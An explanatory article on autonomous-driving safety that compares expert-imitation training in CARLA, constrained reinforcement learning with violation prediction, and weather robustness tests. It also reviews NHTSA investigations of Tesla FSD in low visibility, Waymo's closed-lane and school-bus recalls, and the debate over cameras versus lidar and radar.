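Many researchers train driving policies in CARLA, a simulator of towns and traffic. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual training method to *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou, Koltun and Krähenbühl, 2019). An expert first drives using the simulator's own record of the map and every vehicle. A student then learns to reproduce the expert's driving from cameras and other sensors.

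The standard expert, PDM-Lite, follows hand-written rules. It searches the map for a route, predicts other vehicles' movements from their exact positions and speeds, and brakes to avoid collisions. The student, TransFuser v5, combines a 110-degree camera view with lidar and outputs a path and a target speed. Students of this kind had stopped improving well below the experts' level, and Nguyen and colleagues investigated three mismatches between expert and student as possible causes.

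One mismatch is the information gap between teacher and student described earlier. PDM-Lite reacts to vehicles and pedestrians that the student's sensors do not detect. The new expert, LEAD, ignores anything outside the student's camera view and accounts for darkness and bad weather when estimating what the student could see. It obeys only the traffic lights within that view. Speed-limit signs appear in the images only occasionally, so LEAD also drives no faster than the surrounding traffic, whose speed the student can observe.

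A second mismatch comes from the expert's noiseless readings, which let it drive safely with very small margins. Suppose an oncoming car is 42 m away and travelling at 12 m/s, so it will arrive in 3.5 seconds. The expert needs 3.2 seconds to turn across its path, so it goes. A student that cannot tell 12 m/s from 14 m/s will also turn in front of the faster car, which arrives after 3 seconds. LEAD treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are in such turns. With an extra 5 m on the front of the car, the available time falls to about 3.1 seconds and the expert waits. LEAD also brakes for nearby hazards even when their exact course would miss it, and slows down at night and in heavy rain.

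The student also had too little information about the route. The expert followed a complete path, but the student received a single target point at a time. If that point lay in the next lane, the car steered hard towards it and ignored the traffic in between, even in clear weather on open roads. The network's design encouraged this because a small final component pulled the planned path towards the target after the rest of the network had processed the scene. Nguyen and colleagues removed this component so that the network processes the target and the scene together. They then gave the student the previous and next points as well as the current one.

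CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. If each collision multiplied the factor by 0.6, a car that finished the route with two collisions would score 36, while one that stopped halfway without a collision would score 50. The table shows the score after each change. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 km, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m.

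| | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Student of PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Student of LEAD | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target and scene considered together | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The first change raised the score on long routes by half, although the student's network and the amount of training data stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues corrected the first two mismatches together, so the result does not show which mattered more. Both experts scored 73 on the long routes, but LEAD completed 93% of the distance while PDM-Lite completed all of it. LEAD therefore lost fewer points to infractions, and part of the student's gain may come from copying a more careful driver.

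Infractions per 100 km generally fall with each improvement, except for departures from the route. The old student steered sharply back towards its target whenever it strayed, which was dangerous in traffic but kept it on course. The new student does this less.

### The same driver in an unfamiliar town

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a larger version, TransFuser v6, on routes averaging 12 km in Town13. On a version of the driving score that adjusts infractions for distance, the student scored 14.65 when its training included Town13 and 4.04 when it did not. PDM-Lite scored 58.5.

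Most of the visible loss was in distance covered. The student completed 72% of the routes after training in the town and 40% without it, while the average penalty factor was nearly the same (0.20 and 0.22). These similar averages do not show that it drove equally safely. Without training in the town, the good penalty factors must have come mostly from routes on which the car did not get far, because multiplying 40% by 0.22 gives almost 9, more than twice the actual score of 4.04.

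*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) tested an older TransFuser model in two simulated towns. The model had 1.21 collisions with other vehicles per kilometre on the benchmark's training routes in Town12, and 1.63 on its validation routes in Town13. These rates are high partly because the benchmark stages frequent incidents, about eight per kilometre in Town13. The model rarely ran red lights or stop signs in either town, so it followed formal traffic rules much better than it avoided other cars.

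### Predicting the next violation

LEAD's students learn by copying and have no cost limit. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) studied agents trained under a cost limit, in a constrained Markov decision process that assigned a cost of 2 to each collision or departure from the road. The agents drove in a simulator that replayed real traffic recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan, with other vehicles reacting to the agent.

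The method adds a second network that predicts how many steps remain until the next violation. After each episode, the program labels every step with the number of steps left before the violation, up to a maximum of 60. If the car left the road at step 100, for example, step 90 gets the label 10. The network learns to output a probability for each of 30 time intervals, and the policy receives these probabilities along with its ordinary observation.

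Keswani and Bhattacharyya added this prediction to five constrained algorithms. The table shows the average cost per scene of agents trained on the Waymo recordings, tested first on new Waymo scenes and then, without further training, on nuPlan.

| | Waymo, plain | Waymo, with prediction | nuPlan, plain | nuPlan, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 | 1.52 | 2.13 | 0.86 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 | 1.54 | 2.85 | 1.61 |
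| TRPO-PID | 1.15 | 1.22 | 9.70 | 3.25 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 4.56 |
| P3O | 1.96 | 1.25 | 3.23 | 1.79 |

Plain TRPO-PID had the lowest cost on familiar recordings and the highest on unfamiliar ones, so its low cost in training conditions did not indicate a low cost elsewhere. The prediction reduced cost on nuPlan for four of the five algorithms, but for only two in the opposite direction, from nuPlan to the Waymo recordings.

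Some of the reduction comes from driving less. With the prediction, PPO-Lagrangian's cost on nuPlan fell by 44%, but it completed 52% of the route instead of 74%. Per unit of distance, its cost fell by only about a fifth.

The noise test gave a clearer result. Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random errors to the 120 lidar-like distance readings, with a range of 50 m, that the agents use to perceive obstacles. CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 at fairly low noise levels, while CPO with the prediction stayed below 3 at every level tested. The prediction network uses the same noisy readings, so it cannot add information about the obstacles. It probably makes the information easier to use, and the policy's actions varied much less under noise with the prediction. However, fog is harder to smooth out than random errors because it can affect many neighbouring readings in the same way.

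### Bad weather and blank cameras

Few closed-loop tests, in which the policy's actions determine what it sees next, cover bad weather. Uddin, Raza and colleagues trained a driving policy in the CARLA simulator with heavy rain, fog and darkness (*Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The policy had no collisions in the training town or in one unfamiliar town. In a second unfamiliar town, it had 0.005 collisions per kilometre after adapting to that town.

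These figures are weak evidence that safety survives a change of weather. The policy trained in bad weather from the start, and there is no clear-weather run to compare it with. The driving score in the third town is 214, although a standard driving score cannot exceed 100. The rate of 0.005 is more than 300 times lower than the older TransFuser's 1.63, and differences in routes and traffic could explain much of the gap.

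Most studies instead use open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with a recording of a human driver. With *Bridging Past and Future*, a planning method from 2025, the planned path led to a collision in 0.09% of cases with normal images, 0.22% with only the front camera, and 1.83% with blank images. Such tests can be forgiving because each short plan starts from a position that a human driver reached safely, so errors don't accumulate as they would if the car were really driving blind.

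Adaptation before a test also complicates the comparison. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports 31% fewer collisions across many kinds of sensor corruption, but its method first adapts the model on part of the test data. The improvement therefore reflects performance after some exposure to fog or rain, not the performance of a frozen model.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

An autonomous car can break a rule because it did not detect something, detected it but misunderstood what it meant, or understood it and still chose the wrong action. A better sensor may help with the first failure but does little for the third.

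In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. The investigation followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) focuses on the software that is meant to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, this software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

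That last finding is a failure to detect, but its cause is unclear. Direct sun can wash out part of an image so completely that no software could find the car ahead. In light fog, the car may still be visible as a faint outline that the network has not learned to recognize. Another sensor would be the natural remedy for the first problem and more training images for the second, but the public summary does not separate the two.

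The missing warnings are even harder to classify, because the "and/or" in the finding covers two different faults. The software may have failed to detect that its view had deteriorated, or it may have detected this and failed to act on it by alerting the driver in time. The result for the driver is the same either way. At 30 m/s, a person who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 m before touching the brake, so an alert immediately before a crash is useless as a fallback.

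Tesla began developing an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to the regulator. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It has also said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. This is possible if the sensor's raw readings still contain details that normal image processing discards, but the technique would not let the cameras see through dust.

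In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an Engineering Analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and six further incidents. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that this step typically precedes a recall. The agency believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting, so the true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Calculating a crash rate would also require the distance driven in such weather, which is not available.

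NHTSA's investigation of FSD crashes in low visibility was still active in early December, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article from a Chinese car column. A separate NHTSA investigation covers 58 incidents in which Teslas running FSD appeared to break traffic laws.

### Waymo on closed freeways

Waymo's driverless cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras. In spring 2026 they repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, lists 13 cases. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane next to their own.

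The filing states that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs, but it does not specify whether the sensors missed the signs or the software registered them without identifying the ramp as closed.

For the Bay Area, Waymo says its cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Under the first explanation, the software knows that the lane is closed but moves into it anyway, perhaps to get away from a vehicle braking ahead. Under the second, it treats the closed lane as an empty one. The cars passed between the cones, which suggests that they at least detected them as obstacles, but the filing does not confirm this. The form's field for describing the cause is blank both in NHTSA's copy of the original June filing and in the July amendment.

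If priorities were the cause, the fault lies in how the software weighs one harm against another, as the multiplier λ weighs reward against cost. An absolute ban on entering closed lanes would not be a good fix, because entering one may be right if the only alternative is a collision and no workers are there.

Waymo halted its freeway service in May and said publicly only that it was integrating "recent technical learnings" into the software (quoted in SFist, 2026). The company then recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated them in June. The new software improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside one. These changes address both suspected causes, so they cannot be used to determine which was responsible. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

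The entries started again in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a new recall filing lists at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed the software on 6 November so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

California then barred Waymo from its freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that, according to the state, three cars entered construction zones near Burlingame and another tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The state called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had occurred in connection with the closed lanes, and that it was still working on a remedy.

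Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the company's whole driverless fleet. The new closed-lane filing, as Wilkins quotes it, again lists two faults, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The June update may have corrected only one of these faults, or handled only some cone layouts, but the public record does not show whether either is true.

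### Other failures after detection

Other Waymo recalls are clearer evidence of failures in the later stages. In April 2026, an unoccupied car came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not safely cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes software that detected flooded lanes and slowed the car but did not stop it. Detection therefore worked at least in part, but the car may have misjudged the depth, or its software may have lacked a rule to stop for water that deep.

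The school-bus recall of 2025 concerned cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus, as the law requires, and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* adds that the sensors for avoiding people remained fully working and that no collisions occurred. The cars had evidently detected the bus, but they may have misread its signals or wrongly determined that they could go. The recall for manually directed traffic is similar, since the cars failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them, and interpreting a raised hand as overriding a green light is harder than detecting the officer.

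A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows the opposite problem. A Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. The child suffered minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Cameras and lidar cannot see through an SUV, so the child was probably hidden until very late. The car could still have registered that a school and children were nearby and slowed down in advance. NHTSA's opening summary does not establish whether it was going too fast for the circumstances.

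Waymo maintains that its cars make the roads safer overall. In a statement that Wilkins quotes, it credits them with reducing crashes caused by human impairment, distraction or error. The statement refers to data but gives no figures.

Even an excellent crash record would be compatible with the recalls, because a crash rate is an average over all driving, like the cumulative cost limit in the first section, whereas the rule "do not enter a closed lane" applies at every moment. A crash rate leaves out entries into closed lanes that end without a crash, although a single entry could kill a road worker.

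### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. According to 试驾备忘录, Elon Musk argues that sensors which disagree confuse the system, and that this ambiguity is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. Tesla built its own high-resolution radar and fitted it to some cars, but dropped it because it made the combined signal worse. The company relies instead on a very large amount of driving data from its customers' cars. In November 2026 it changed how FSD sets its speed in bad weather.

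Adding a sensor can make a car less safe if its designers combine conflicting readings badly. Suppose a camera misses one vehicle in 1,000, radar misses one in 100, and their errors are independent. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a vehicle will miss only one in 100,000, but it will also brake for every false alarm from either sensor, and needless braking on a freeway can cause a rear-end collision. A car that brakes only when both sensors report a vehicle will have fewer false alarms, but it will miss about 11 vehicles in 1,000, compared with one in 1,000 for the camera alone.

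If glare from low sun makes the camera miss half of all vehicles but doesn't affect the radar, a car that brakes on either sensor's report still misses only one in 200. This is the argument for redundant sensors, and it depends on the sensors failing at different times. Heavy rain weakens the argument somewhat because it can degrade several sensors at once.

A network can learn how much to rely on each sensor, so engineers need not choose a fixed rule. Nguyen and colleagues trained versions of TransFuser v6 with different sets of sensors, but every version had 360-degree camera coverage and the same image network.

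| | Bench2Drive routes completed without infraction | Longest6 v2 driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 79.5% | 43 |
| Cameras and lidar | 85.6% | 52 |
| Cameras and radar | 85.3% | 52 |
| Cameras, lidar and radar | 84.3% | 54 |

Adding either lidar or radar to the camera cut the share of failed routes from about 20% to about 15%, and adding both was hardly better than adding one. Both sensors measure distance directly, which a camera does not, so the second probably adds little new information. There was no sign that conflicts between sensors hurt performance, although simulated sensors may conflict less than real ones.

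The same experiments also provide some support for Tesla's position. TransFuser v6 scored 43 on the long routes with cameras alone, while its predecessor scored 23 with cameras and lidar. The newer model had more training data, a wider camera view and a better expert, and together these changes more than made up for the missing lidar.

Cost used to be a strong reason to choose cameras over lidar, but it is now a weaker one. According to 试驾备忘录, lidar units now cost on the order of a thousand yuan, and Chinese manufacturers fit them even to cars that sell for around 100,000 yuan.

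The road cases do not settle how much additional sensors help. The Tesla crashes happened in conditions that impair cameras, and some involved a vehicle directly ahead, whose distance and speed radar can measure without light. Waymo's cars had lidar and radar and still drove into closed lanes, because a car can measure its distance to a cone without understanding what the cone means. Comparing the two fleets' accident rates would not isolate the effect of lidar, because the fleets differ in too many other ways. Tesla's drivers supervise the software and can intervene, while Waymo restricts where its cars may go and can assist them remotely.

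Tesla's files may contain a better comparison. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of camera-only perception. The request does not disclose what the document contains. The agency also asked how far away each version of the system since 2020 could detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for any tests from before and after Tesla removed radar. Such tests would compare Tesla cars with and without radar, though the software also changed over those years.
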